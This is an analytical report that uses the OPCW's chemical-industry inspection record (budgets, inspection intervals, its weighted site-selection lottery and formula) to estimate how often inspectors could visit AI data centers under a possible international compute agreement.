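# Inspecting AI Compute Facilities: Capacity, Site Selection and Frequency

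## What an inspection system has to decide

On-site inspection is a way to check whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. An inspectorate sends inspectors to places where a violation could happen, and they compare what they find with what the parties have declared. Nuclear and chemical arms control have relied on this method for decades. Some researchers who favor an international agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed it for data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. No such agreement existed in early December 2026, so any figure for an AI inspectorate is an estimate that depends on its assumptions.

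Whoever sets up an inspectorate has to decide its capacity, how it selects sites and the interval between visits. Capacity is the amount of inspection that the members pay for each year. They can measure it in visits or in inspector-days (one inspector working for one day on a mission). Site selection is the procedure for choosing which declared sites to visit in a given year. The interval is the time between visits to the same site, and it matters a good deal whether the operator can predict the next visit.

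### How a fixed budget ties the decisions together

Suppose the members pay for 400 inspector-days a year, and each visit takes four inspectors five days. The inspectorate can then make 20 visits a year. The inspection rate is the number of visits a year divided by the number of sites open to inspection, and its inverse is the average number of years between visits to a site. If visits to a site come at even intervals of length *T*, and a violation there lasts for a shorter time *d*, the chance that a visit falls during the violation is *d/T*, provided the violator cannot foresee the dates. The table applies this to 20 visits spread evenly over 10, 100 or 1,000 sites.

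| Sites | Inspection rate | Average interval | Chance of a visit during a three-month violation | Chance of a visit within three years if the violation persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200% | 6 months | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 20% | 5 years | 5% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50 years | 0.5% | 6% |

These figures are upper limits on the detection probability, the chance that the inspectorate finds a violation that took place, because inspectors who visit during a violation may not recognize it. If they recognize it on only half of those visits, the 50% in the first row falls to 25%. The figures also apply only if the operator can't predict the visits. An operator who knows that inspectors come every January and July can fit a three-month violation between visits, which reduces the chance of detection to zero even though the inspectorate spends the same amount.

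The inspectorate does not have to spread its visits evenly. With 100 sites, it could visit the five largest twice a year and use its other ten visits on the remaining 95, inspecting each of those about once every nine and a half years. Whether that is an improvement depends on where a violator would choose to operate, and a violator who knows the plan may prefer a small site. The inspectorate could also make each visit more thorough. If that takes eight people instead of four, the same 400 inspector-days cover ten visits, and every interval in the table doubles.

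### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, is a useful precedent because its inspectors also look for a prohibited use of ordinary industrial equipment. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), member states may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, use or transfer chemical weapons. They must destroy any they own, and either destroy their chemical weapons production facilities or convert them to peaceful purposes.

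The treaty does not close the chemical industry, so it needs a way to tell lawful production from unlawful. Each state declares its relevant plants and activities, and inspectors check the declarations. Three lists, the Schedules, sort the chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much legitimate industry needs them:

- Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, mainly ones that states developed or used as weapons. The nerve agent sarin is an example.
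- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve weapons production but have certain legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, from which a chemist can make mustard gas, belongs here.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that could serve weapons production but that industry makes in large quantities for significant legitimate uses. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War and now an ingredient of plastics, is one.

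States must also declare other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). These plants make ordinary organic chemicals above a set tonnage and handle no scheduled chemicals, but some have equipment that could be used for weapons-related production. OCPFs are the largest class of plant under the treaty, yet inspectors visit a smaller share of them than of any other class. An AI agreement would probably face the same difficulty with data centers, since most would be doing lawful work on machines that could also do prohibited work.

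A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site and requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections by the end of August 2025. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site, declared or not, that one state requests in another because it suspects a violation. The suspected state has no right to refuse, though a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

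Syria's case shows that an inspectorate can learn only so much from declarations. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the weapons Syria had declared. But the OPCW was never able to confirm that the declaration was complete. It also documented many uses of chemical weapons in Syria after the country joined, and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces. A higher inspection rate at declared sites would not by itself have shown whether the declaration was complete.

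The OPCW also checks some activities more closely than others. Its inspectors monitored the destruction of weapons stockpiles continuously, but they visit chemical plants only occasionally. An AI agreement could similarly distinguish sites that need continuous monitoring (cameras, seals, meters or logs that record what happens between visits) from sites where occasional visits are enough.

### What inspectors would find in an AI data center

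When counting sites, an AI data center is one or more neighboring buildings that have the same owner or operator and house accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100. A server holds several accelerators, and servers are stacked in racks, which are metal cabinets about as tall as a person. Because sites hold different chip models, analysts often convert capacity into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100.

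Cables and switches connect the accelerators within a rack and the racks with one another. This network matters to an inspector because training a large model splits one calculation across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. Power and cooling equipment takes up much of the rest of the site. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw about 7 megawatts, excluding other equipment. That is roughly the average consumption of several thousand American homes. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. The substations that supply the power and the chillers and cooling towers that remove the heat are hard to conceal.

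Many frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, rent at least some of their computing capacity as tenants in data centers they do not own. The owner can show an inspector the hardware but may know little about the tenant's work.

Most proposals would limit computing capacity, largely for practical reasons. Training an advanced model takes data, algorithms and computation. Anyone can copy data and algorithms without leaving a trace outside the computer, but chips are physical, scarce and countable. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart adds that the most capable models tend to be those trained at the largest scale, which makes training computation a useful proxy for capability. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of very powerful AI.) MIRI acknowledges that the proxy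 is imperfect. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, so a limit that is adequate one year may be too loose a few years later.

MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, since many data centers don't train AI and the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. That seems right for record-keeping, but inspectors still have to travel to buildings, and the number of visits depends on how many buildings the chips occupy.

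In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) instead propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to the premises and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. This would expose trade secrets to a rival, but Choussat and Khoja argue that the extra loss would be small because states can already steal most of these secrets. Nobody has tried such an arrangement between rival states, and a government that expects a larger loss would have good reason to refuse.

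### Three rules that need different visits

**Declared chips are where they should be.** To check this rule, inspectors count accelerators, compare them with the declaration and look for tampering. MIRI thinks such visits could begin almost immediately with current technology if states granted access. Evidence of a missing chip tends to last, because the rack stays short until the operator refills it. Inspections can therefore be fairly far apart, provided that operators cannot move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors. In principle, inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by having it answer signals from several servers, since the delays limit how far away it can be. This would be unreliable with current chips, because a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and answer from somewhere else.

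**No threshold run is under way.** A threshold run is a training run that uses more computation than the agreement allows. Checking for one is harder, because most chips that train models can also do inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. The racks look the same for both uses, and a prohibited run may end before the next visit. If the limit were, for example, 10^26 operations, and each H100 sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second (about 40% of its nominal maximum), a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 29 days. A single unannounced visit a year would have roughly an 8% chance of falling within that period. A cluster of 10,000 would need about 290 days.

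For this rule, a visit is useful mainly because inspectors can learn what a facility has done since the last one. MIRI lists several ways to do this. Operators can log what their chips do for later audit, inspectors can rerun a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and meters can record power draw and network traffic, which look different in large-scale training. Inspectors could also limit the bandwidth between groups of chips to make a large run impractical. MIRI concedes that the indirect methods are hard to secure against a determined cheat. It also warns that watching only the largest data centers gives a violator a reason to split a run across many smaller ones. If the inspectorate responds by adding smaller sites to its list, the same 20 visits have to cover more sites.

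**Every large cluster must be declared.** Routine inspections cannot test compliance with this rule, because the inspectorate chooses sites from a list that doesn't include hidden ones. To find a hidden site, Choussat and Khoja propose obtaining production and sales records from the leading chip producers, comparing the totals with the computing capacity that developers have declared, and using satellite images and electricity consumption as a further check. Inspectors would visit only if this evidence pointed to a particular place, and the visit would resemble a challenge inspection.

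Choussat and Khoja expect this method to give a confident count of the chips in existence, because so few companies make them. The count would be reliable only if every important producer, including those in China, opened its records. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China built up its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that continued, Nvidia's sales records would cover less and less of China's capacity. The count would probably also miss some chips that changed hands before the agreement began, because resale and smuggling make them harder to trace.

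### Where things stand in late 2026

Interest in such tools has grown inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The group asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down now.

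Diplomacy between the United States and China has not reached the subject of inspections. A September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that major military operations should always involve a human decision. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent capacity. None of these reported steps limits training, requires a state to declare its chips or admits a foreign inspector to a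 data center. AsiaOne reported that the two presidents were due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

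## The OPCW's record of industry inspections

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections each year from 2015 to 2019. The total fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and has not fully recovered. The OPCW's annual report on 2024 (2025) lists 160 inspections for 2022, 196 for 2023 and 200 for 2024. Inspectors made another 200 visits in 2025, across 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). At the 2019 pace, they would have made 528 more visits from 2020 to 2025, more than two years' worth.

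The total is the same five years in a row because member states set it in the budget. The secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, then plans its missions to reach that number. The budget adopted in November 2025 provides for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. These totals reflect how many inspections the members agreed to pay for, so they are weak evidence of how many it would take to detect a violation.

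### Coverage by class of plant

The treaty exempts declared plants that handle smaller amounts of chemicals from inspection. At the end of 2024, states had declared 5,502 facilities, of which 5,072 were above the threshold for inspection. The exemption matters most for Schedule 2 plants, half of which are exempt. The table gives the OPCW's figures for 2024. The intervals and the inspector-days per visit are calculated by dividing these figures.

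| Class | Sites open to inspection | Inspections | Share visited | Average interval | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years | 98 | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years | 1,141 | 8 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 years | 2,223 | 11 |

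At the 2024 rate, the average OCPF would wait about 32 years for a visit (4,441 divided by 137). If every OCPF had the same 3.1% chance of selection each year, about half would still be waiting after 22 years and more than a third after 32. The real selection procedure gives plants unequal chances, so these figures are rough.

Schedule 3 plants had a slightly lower inspection rate (2.7%) than OCPFs. The real difference may be smaller, or there may be none, because some sites fall into more than one class. Once inspectors have visited a mixed site under one set of rules, the OPCW treats it as already inspected when it draws Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, so it should be drawn less often.

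A Schedule 2 visit takes more than twice as many inspector-days as an OCPF visit. The 755 inspector-days used on Schedule 2 plants in 2024 could have covered about 90 more OCPF visits, which would have raised the share of OCPFs inspected that year from 3% to 5%. Using them on Schedule 2 plants seems defensible, because those plants handle chemicals much closer to being usable as weapons, and even at 5% the average OCPF would still be inspected only about once every 20 years.

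Industry visits took up only 63% of the 3,530 inspector-days in 2024. Most of the rest went to old and abandoned chemical weapons and to non-routine missions. The non-routine missions alone used 820 inspector-days, enough for 98 OCPF visits. An inspectorate that plans only for routine visits would have to cancel some of them whenever an investigation came up.

To save on travel, the OPCW increasingly sends one team to several sites on the same trip. It ran 54 of these sequential missions in 2024, up from 48 in 2023. Of the 2024 missions, 12 covered more than one country.

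### Limits in the treaty

The treaty's Verification Annex, which contains the detailed rules for inspectors, limits how the OPCW can distribute its visits. It also sets how much warning a plant gets and how long inspectors may stay.

| Class | Minimum notice before arrival at the plant | Maximum length of visit | Maximum visits per plant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | No standard figure | No standard figure | No fixed limit |
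| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |
| OCPF | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |

The number, length and timing of visits to a Schedule 1 facility depend on the risk it poses. In the other classes, the inspectors and the state can agree to extend a visit.

Five days' notice gives the operator of an ordinary chemical plant time to stop a prohibited process, clean the equipment and tidy the records. The notice period may get longer, since in 2024 member states discussed increasing it. Moving thousands of accelerators out of a data center within five days would be difficult and conspicuous, but an operator can stop a training run in minutes.

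The limit of two visits a year hardly affects OCPFs, which inspectors visit once every few decades. The same limit in an AI agreement would rule out quarterly visits to the largest data centers.

Each state also has a yearly limit on Schedule 3 and OCPF visits combined. The limit is three visits plus 5% of the state's declared sites in the two classes, up to a maximum of 20 visits. A state reaches that maximum at 340 sites.

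| Declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites in the state | Maximum visits per year | Highest possible inspection rate | Shortest possible average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 5 years |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 12.5 years |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 50 years |

Overall, the budget limits inspections more than the cap on visits to each state does. The basic allowance of three visits per state would permit roughly 240 a year across the 80 states with sites open to inspection, but inspectors made only 147 Schedule 3 and OCPF visits in 2024. With a larger budget, the state cap would restrict inspections mainly in countries with big chemical industries.

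The formula protects those countries from a heavy burden, but it also lowers the maximum inspection rate as a state's industry grows. It would be a poor rule for AI if a few countries held most of the data centers, because the states with the most computing capacity would then have the lowest maximum rates.

### What the visits found

The OPCW recorded no "uncertainty", its term for an unresolved doubt about compliance, in any of the 200 inspections in 2024. Under the Verification Annex, the director-general must ask the state to clarify any uncertainty and inform the Executive Council if it remains. Eleven inspections raised lesser issues that required further attention. After 108 inspections, just over half, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. In three cases, errors in the declaration led inspectors to an OCPF that was not open to inspection.

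Most of these findings concern paperwork. If the three mistaken visits were typical, about 100 of the 4,441 listed OCPFs should not be on the list, but three cases are too few for a firm estimate.

The OPCW also checks declarations without traveling, by comparing what exporters and importers report. For 2023, states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals in quantities above the declaration threshold, and the two sides' figures disagreed in 567 of them, or 70%. Differences in timing and bookkeeping can produce such mismatches, so the figure does not imply diversion on that scale. But a real diversion would be hard to pick out among so many mismatches. An AI agreement that compared chip sales with declared holdings would need much more consistent records than these.

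**Compliance or weak detection?** The absence of serious findings is some, but limited, evidence that states comply. If the 137 inspected OCPFs were a random sample and inspectors recognized every violation they came across, finding none would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 95 of the 4,441 plants were in violation. If inspectors recognized only half of the violations, the bound would rise to about 190. A single violating plant had a 97% chance of not being visited that year.

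Inspectors might also miss a carefully hidden violation. They took chemical samples on only six of the 200 visits in 2024. Sampling was uncommon even before the pandemic, taking place on 11 of 241 visits in 2015 and six of 241 in 2019. On the other visits, inspectors had to rely on evidence such as equipment, records and what staff told them. A plant that had stopped prohibited work and altered its records could look normal on that evidence, though a sample might still detect residues.

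The OPCW's special inspections in Syria show what closer scrutiny can find. A 2016 decision of the Executive Council requires inspectors to visit two sites of a Syrian state research center twice a year, with sampling and access to every room. In the third round, in November 2018, they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites, Barzah. When inspectors returned six years later, Syria had still not provided enough information to close the matter. Comparing these inspections with routine visits is unfair, because the OPCW already had doubts about Syria's chemical weapons program, so a violation was more likely there than at an average chemical plant. Still, a tour of the buildings would not have revealed the chemical or the gaps in the official explanation.

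Another Syrian case shows how evidence can be lost during a delay. In August 2025, experts from the former government's weapons program told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The visit had to wait for security guarantees, and when the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that may have come from them. Syria opened an investigation. The same problem arises whenever evidence can be moved before inspectors arrive, although this was not a routine industry visit and the delay was far longer than five days.

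Deterrence could also explain the clean record. A state that wanted chemical weapons would have good reason to avoid a declared plant, even one with a 3% chance of a visit, and to work somewhere inspectors don't go. Routine inspections would then be useful because they make declared plants unattractive for weapons work, even though they find nothing. The results for 2024 fit this explanation as well as they fit general compliance. They make it unlikely that obvious violations are common among declared plants, but they cannot exclude a few violations, or well-hidden ones.

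### The dispute over 241 inspections

India and the United Kingdom want the OPCW to return to its earlier total of 241 inspections a year. In *Agenda 10(e)*, a statement on the draft budget for 2026 and 2027, India regretted that the draft provided for only 210 inspections in 2026 and argued that 241 would fit within zero nominal growth, meaning a budget held constant in euros without adjusting for inflation. In *Agenda Item 13*, delivered when the conference of member states considered the budget, India said that 241 would restore the old level rather than raise it. It also cited a decision of the 2023 conference in support, although the mandated totals for both 2024 and 2025 were 200. India proposed covering any shortfall in 2027 with the 2024 cash surplus, which consists of late contributions, miscellaneous income and released commitments. It also asked for savings in administration.

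The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the planned return to 241 industry inspections in 2027. In March 2026, the British ambassador, Rampling, repeated that support in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* and also asked for more regular funding for the missions in Syria.

India argues from precedent and from the importance of industry inspections to the treaty. It does not estimate how much more 241 visits would detect, and the gain would probably be modest. If all 41 visits above the 2024 level went to OCPFs, the share visited each year would rise from 3.1% to 4.0% and the average interval would fall from 32 years to 25. That change would matter little to a plant manager planning a violation that lasts a few months. The stronger reason to restore the total may be political, because members that get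 used to a lower number during a crisis may not return to the higher one afterward.

The case for a lower total is mainly financial. With zero nominal growth, the budget pays for fewer inspections as prices rise. In March 2026 the director-general warned that the secretariat might not complete the year's 210 inspections, citing higher travel and mission costs, worsening security, and operational restrictions in several member states. More money would help with the costs but would not by itself make it safe for inspectors to enter a country.

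The OPCW's work in Syria competes with industry inspections for resources. The OPCW has kept a continuous presence there since October 2025, and more than 100 locations may have been involved in the former government's weapons program. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), the Republic of Korea welcomed the first inclusion of a special fund for Syria in the proposed budget. An extra 41 industry inspections would need about 340 inspector-days if all were at OCPFs, or 460 at the average for all classes. Both figures are well below the 820 inspector-days that non-routine missions used in 2024, but those missions may well need more in the next few years.

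Despite the warning, the 2026 inspections began on schedule. By the Executive Council's March session, inspectors had completed 45 of the 210 planned, or 21%, in about 19% of the year. But on 23 November, Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

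Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quoted Dallafior in *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) as saying that the pause would begin on 1 December unless the arrears arrived soon, and that the secretariat would use it to assess the situation and review its plans for 2027. If the secretariat had spread the 210 inspections evenly over the year, a December without any would reduce the total by 17 or 18, to about 192. The outcome was still open in early December.

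The 241 inspections planned for 2027 are also in doubt. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on the draft 2027 budget, but it gives only the decision's title, so it is unclear whether the draft kept the 241 inspections. The Council's approval is not final, because the Council submits the draft to the conference of all member states, as the OPCW (2025) recalled in its budget decision for 2026 and 2027. Even if the draft kept all 241, they might not all take place, because Dallafior announced her review of the 2027 plans more than six weeks after the Council's decision. India's proposal to draw on the 2024 surplus was meant for an ordinary shortfall, but unpaid contributions had reached about €20 million by November.

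## How the OPCW chooses plants, and the dispute over its method

The secretariat's choice of where to send inspectors matters most for OCPFs, of which the OPCW visited only 130 in 2025. Under the treaty, the secretariat must select these sites at random, but three factors should also influence the selection: an equitable geographical distribution of inspections, the information the secretariat holds about each site, and proposals from member states. The secretariat therefore runs a weighted lottery, in which some sites have a better chance of selection than others. Member states have never agreed how their proposals should count, so each version of the lottery since 2007 has been provisional.

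### From drawing states to drawing sites

When OCPF inspections began in 2000, the secretariat chose sites by a two-step lottery. It drew a member state, giving every state the same chance, and then drew one of that state's sites (Gulay and Forman, 2015, *Data Analytics and the CWC*). This spread the visits across many countries, but it made a site's chance of selection depend mainly on how many other sites its country had. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, counted 360 declared OCPFs in 2007. Those 360 sites together had the same chance as the only OCPF in another state.

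In 2007 the director-general introduced a new method, known by its document number, S/641, which the secretariat used to choose sites for 2008 to 2011. It drew sites directly from a single worldwide pool. Each site's chance of selection depended partly on the number of sites in its state and partly on its own characteristics, so a state with a large chemical industry could now expect more visits than a state with a small one.

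Members soon wanted the lottery to favor the sites most relevant to the treaty. A review conference noted this in 2008, and the Executive Council repeated it twice in 2010. Two ambassadors, Fauziah Mohamad Taib and Pieter de Savornin Lohman, then led consultations and recommended changes that would not require states to declare more. The director-general adopted the changes in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), known as S/962. This method has governed the selection of OCPFs since January 2012, though the OPCW still called it interim in 2023.

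### The relevance score

S/962 gives every OCPF a score, called A15, that estimates how relevant the site is to the purpose of the treaty:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of plants on the site that make the organic chemicals covered by this class | The count itself |
| M | Yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
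| G | Main product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if at least one plant on the site makes them; otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the previous ten years; otherwise the number of years since the last one, divided by 10 |

The product groups come from the United Nations' standard trade classification. Pharmaceuticals, pesticides and a group that includes organo-inorganic compounds get a G of 7. Groups such as plastics get a 3, and groups such as soaps, fertilizers and simple hydrocarbons get a 1. Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine matter because many chemical weapons contain them. For example, sarin contains both phosphorus and fluorine. Medium-sized production scores higher than very large production, probably because the largest plants tend to make one bulk product on equipment that would be hard to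 convert.

A site with two plants, at least one of which makes phosphorus compounds, might produce 5,000 tonnes of pesticides a year. If inspectors have never visited it, its score is 2^1.5 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or about 416. An uninspected site with one plant that makes 500 tonnes of a simple hydrocarbon a year scores 1.

The secretariat set the current values of G by comparing scores with what inspectors had seen on earlier visits, so the score should be a fair guide to which sites inspectors consider relevant. No one knows whether it also predicts violations, because testing that would require a record of violations at OCPFs, and routine inspections have not produced one.

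The formula is public, and every input except the date of the last inspection comes from the state's own declaration. If the pesticide site declared a product group with a G of 1 and left out its phosphorus chemistry, its score would fall from 416 to about 8. Inspectors might notice the false declaration if they came, but the lower score would make a visit less likely. The OPCW acknowledged in 2011 that late or inaccurate declarations could leave a site out of the draw or send inspectors to irrelevant sites.

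### Pools and points

Each year the secretariat ranks the uninspected sites within each state by score. The top third goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. It then merges the states' pools into worldwide pools A, B and C. Sites already inspected go into a separate pool D.

The director-general first sets aside a share of the year's visits for pool D. That share was 5% from 2005 to 2011 and had risen to 20% (34 of 169 visits) by 2015. Of the remaining visits, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. The secretariat chose these percentages after running simulations and described them as a balance between targeting and deterrence, since an operator with a low-scoring site can't rule out a visit.

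Sites are ranked within each state, so a state's highest-scoring third enters pool A even if all its sites score low by world standards. If a state has only one uninspected site, that site goes into pool B whatever its score, because one third of one rounds to zero for pool A, while pool B rounds up.

Within each pool, the secretariat calculates every site's chance as follows:

1. It gives each state geographical points equal to 1 + ½√*n*, where *n* is the number of the state's sites in the pool. The state's geographical share is its points divided by the points of all states.
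2. It gives each state technical points equal to 1 + ½√*S*, where *S* is the sum of the scores of those sites, and works out the technical share in the same way.
3. It averages the two shares. The result is the chance that a given draw from the pool selects a site in that state.
4. It divides the geographical share equally among the state's sites and the technical share in proportion to their scores. A site's chance is the average of the two portions.

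The square roots limit how many points go to the states with the most industry. A state with four times as many sites as another gets less than twice as many geographical points. The constant of 1 matters most for the smallest states, because it makes up much of their total.

### An example with two states

Suppose that only two states have uninspected sites, a large one with 900 and a small one with nine. In both, a third of the sites score 416, a third score 21 and a third score 1, so the pesticide site from the earlier example would be in pool A and the hydrocarbon site in pool C. The large state's size is realistic, because in 2022 four states had between 50 and 350 sites in each pool.

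In pool A, the large state has 300 sites and gets 9.7 geographical points, while the small state has three sites and gets 1.9, so their geographical shares are 84% and 16%. The scores add up to about 125,000 and 1,250, which gives 178 and 19 technical points, or shares of 90% and 10%. Averaging the two sets of shares gives each draw from pool A an 87% chance of selecting the large state and a 13% chance of selecting the small one. The large state has 100 times as many sites but can expect fewer than seven times as many visits.

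The table gives each site's chance of selection in an average draw for a first visit, allowing for how often the secretariat draws from each pool. The last column gives the chance if all 909 sites were in one pool, as under the 2007 method, but with the current score.

| Site | Score | Chance per draw with three pools | Chance per draw with a single pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 416 | 0.25% | 0.19% |
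| Large state | 1 | 0.014% | 0.048% |
| Small state | 416 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Small state | 1 | 0.27% | 0.75% |

In a single pool, a site with a score 416 times as high is only three to four times as likely to be drawn. This is because half of each site's chance comes from the geographical share, which is divided equally among the sites in its state, whatever their scores. With three pools, the higher-scoring site is about 13 times as likely to be drawn in the small state and 18 times as likely in the large one. So most of the targeting comes from the 85-10-5 split between pools.

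A site's location affects its chance of being drawn about as much as its score does. A site that scores 416 is nearly 15 times as likely to be drawn in the small state as in the large one. Even the small state's hydrocarbon site is slightly more likely to be drawn than the large state's pesticide site. Adding more states would lower all these chances and change the ratios somewhat, but sites in large states would still be less likely to be drawn than similar sites in small ones. Under the original two-step lottery, a site in the small state would have been 100 times as likely to be drawn as an identical site in the large one.

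### How well the lottery finds relevant sites

The OPCW publishes a yearly assessment of the method. The 2023 *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* covers the plan for 2022. That year's budget paid for only 110 OCPF visits, but the assessment uses a selection of 162, the number budgeted for 2021, because the OPCW judged that 110 would not accurately reflect the method's performance. The report's figures therefore describe the plants selected by the lottery rather than those inspectors visited.

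The assessment classes a site as highly relevant if it scores at least 100. Such sites made up 22% of those open to inspection and 40% of the planned visits. The table compares this with figures from the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020 and 2022). The last column is a highly relevant site's chance of selection divided by any other site's, calculated from the rounded percentages.

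| Year of inspections | High-relevance share of sites | High-relevance share of visits | Relative chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16% | 31% | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 22% | 37% | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 22% | 40% | 2.4 |

A high-relevance site was thus a little more than twice as likely to get a visit as other sites. This targeting was real but weaker than the OPCW forecast in 2011, when it expected 54% of visits to go to sites with scores of 100 or more. The 2020 assessment suggests one reason for a decline is that each year's inspections leave fewer high-scoring sites that have never had a visit.

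The score also does little once a site is in a pool. About 70% of all visits go to pool A, and for 2022 its sites and planned visits compared as follows:

| Score | Share of sites in pool A | Share of visits from pool A | Visits relative to number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% | 1.8 |
| 10 to 99 | 49% | 33% | 0.7 |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% | 1.1 |

The lowest-scoring sites in pool A had the best chance of a visit. If the score had worked as intended, the last column would instead rise from top to bottom. The lowest-scoring sites were also overrepresented in 2019 and 2021, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The formula is probably the cause. Many low-scoring sites are presumably in pool A because they are the best of a small state's few sites, and the geographical points give each site in a small state a high chance of a visit.

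The 2023 assessment says in its findings that the method selected relatively more low-relevance sites and relatively fewer high-relevance ones, but says the opposite in its conclusions. The 2019 and 2021 assessments contain the same contradiction in nearly the same words, which suggests that the drafters carried the text over from year to year.

Both statements could be true if they rest on different comparisons. The median score was 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, so probably about half of all uninspected sites scored below 10. The pool A figures imply that those sites received roughly 30% of first visits. That is less than their share of the sites, as the conclusions say, but well above the 16% that the OPCW forecast in 2011 for visits of all kinds. The findings would make sense if the comparison were with a forecast, though the assessment does not say so.

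The OPCW's verdict on its method has become more favorable without much change in the results. In 2020 it wrote that the method "partially achieves" its goals and recommended improvements, including a better calculation of the chances of selection within each pool. In assessments published in 2022 and 2023, it wrote that the method achieves its goals, though it repeated both times that the score has little effect within a pool. The share of visits going to high-relevance sites rose from 31% to 40% between 2019 and 2022, but these sites had also become more common, and their chance of being visited relative to other sites was about the same as before.

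### Running out of uninspected sites

In October 2011, the Executive Council adopted guidelines that set competing aims for the lottery. Facilities that have never been inspected get priority. Each year, at least 50%, and preferably 60%, of the states with inspectable facilities should have an industry inspection, and no state should go more than about eight years between inspections.

The plan for 2022 reached 42 of 79 such states, or 53%. The figure was 52% in 2019, after the number of states receiving OCPF visits had fallen for several years. The secretariat adjusted the method that year, and the number of states due for a visit rose from 37 to 46 in the 2020 plan. The OPCW had warned that the improvement would probably not last, and the number fell to 40 in the 2021 plan.

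This decline is hard to stop because most states are running out of uninspected sites. By 2022, three quarters of the 79 states had none or almost none left, and another 15 were a few years from that point. Only four or five states would then have many left. Yearly limits on visits to each state already prevent some of the visits selected in those few states, and the secretariat reassigns them to other states in the order of the draw.

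Suppose only five states still had uninspected OCPFs. At the treaty's maximum of 20 visits per state, those five could receive at most 100 visits in total. Of the 130 OCPF visits the OPCW made in 2025, at least 30 (23%) would then have had to be repeat visits.

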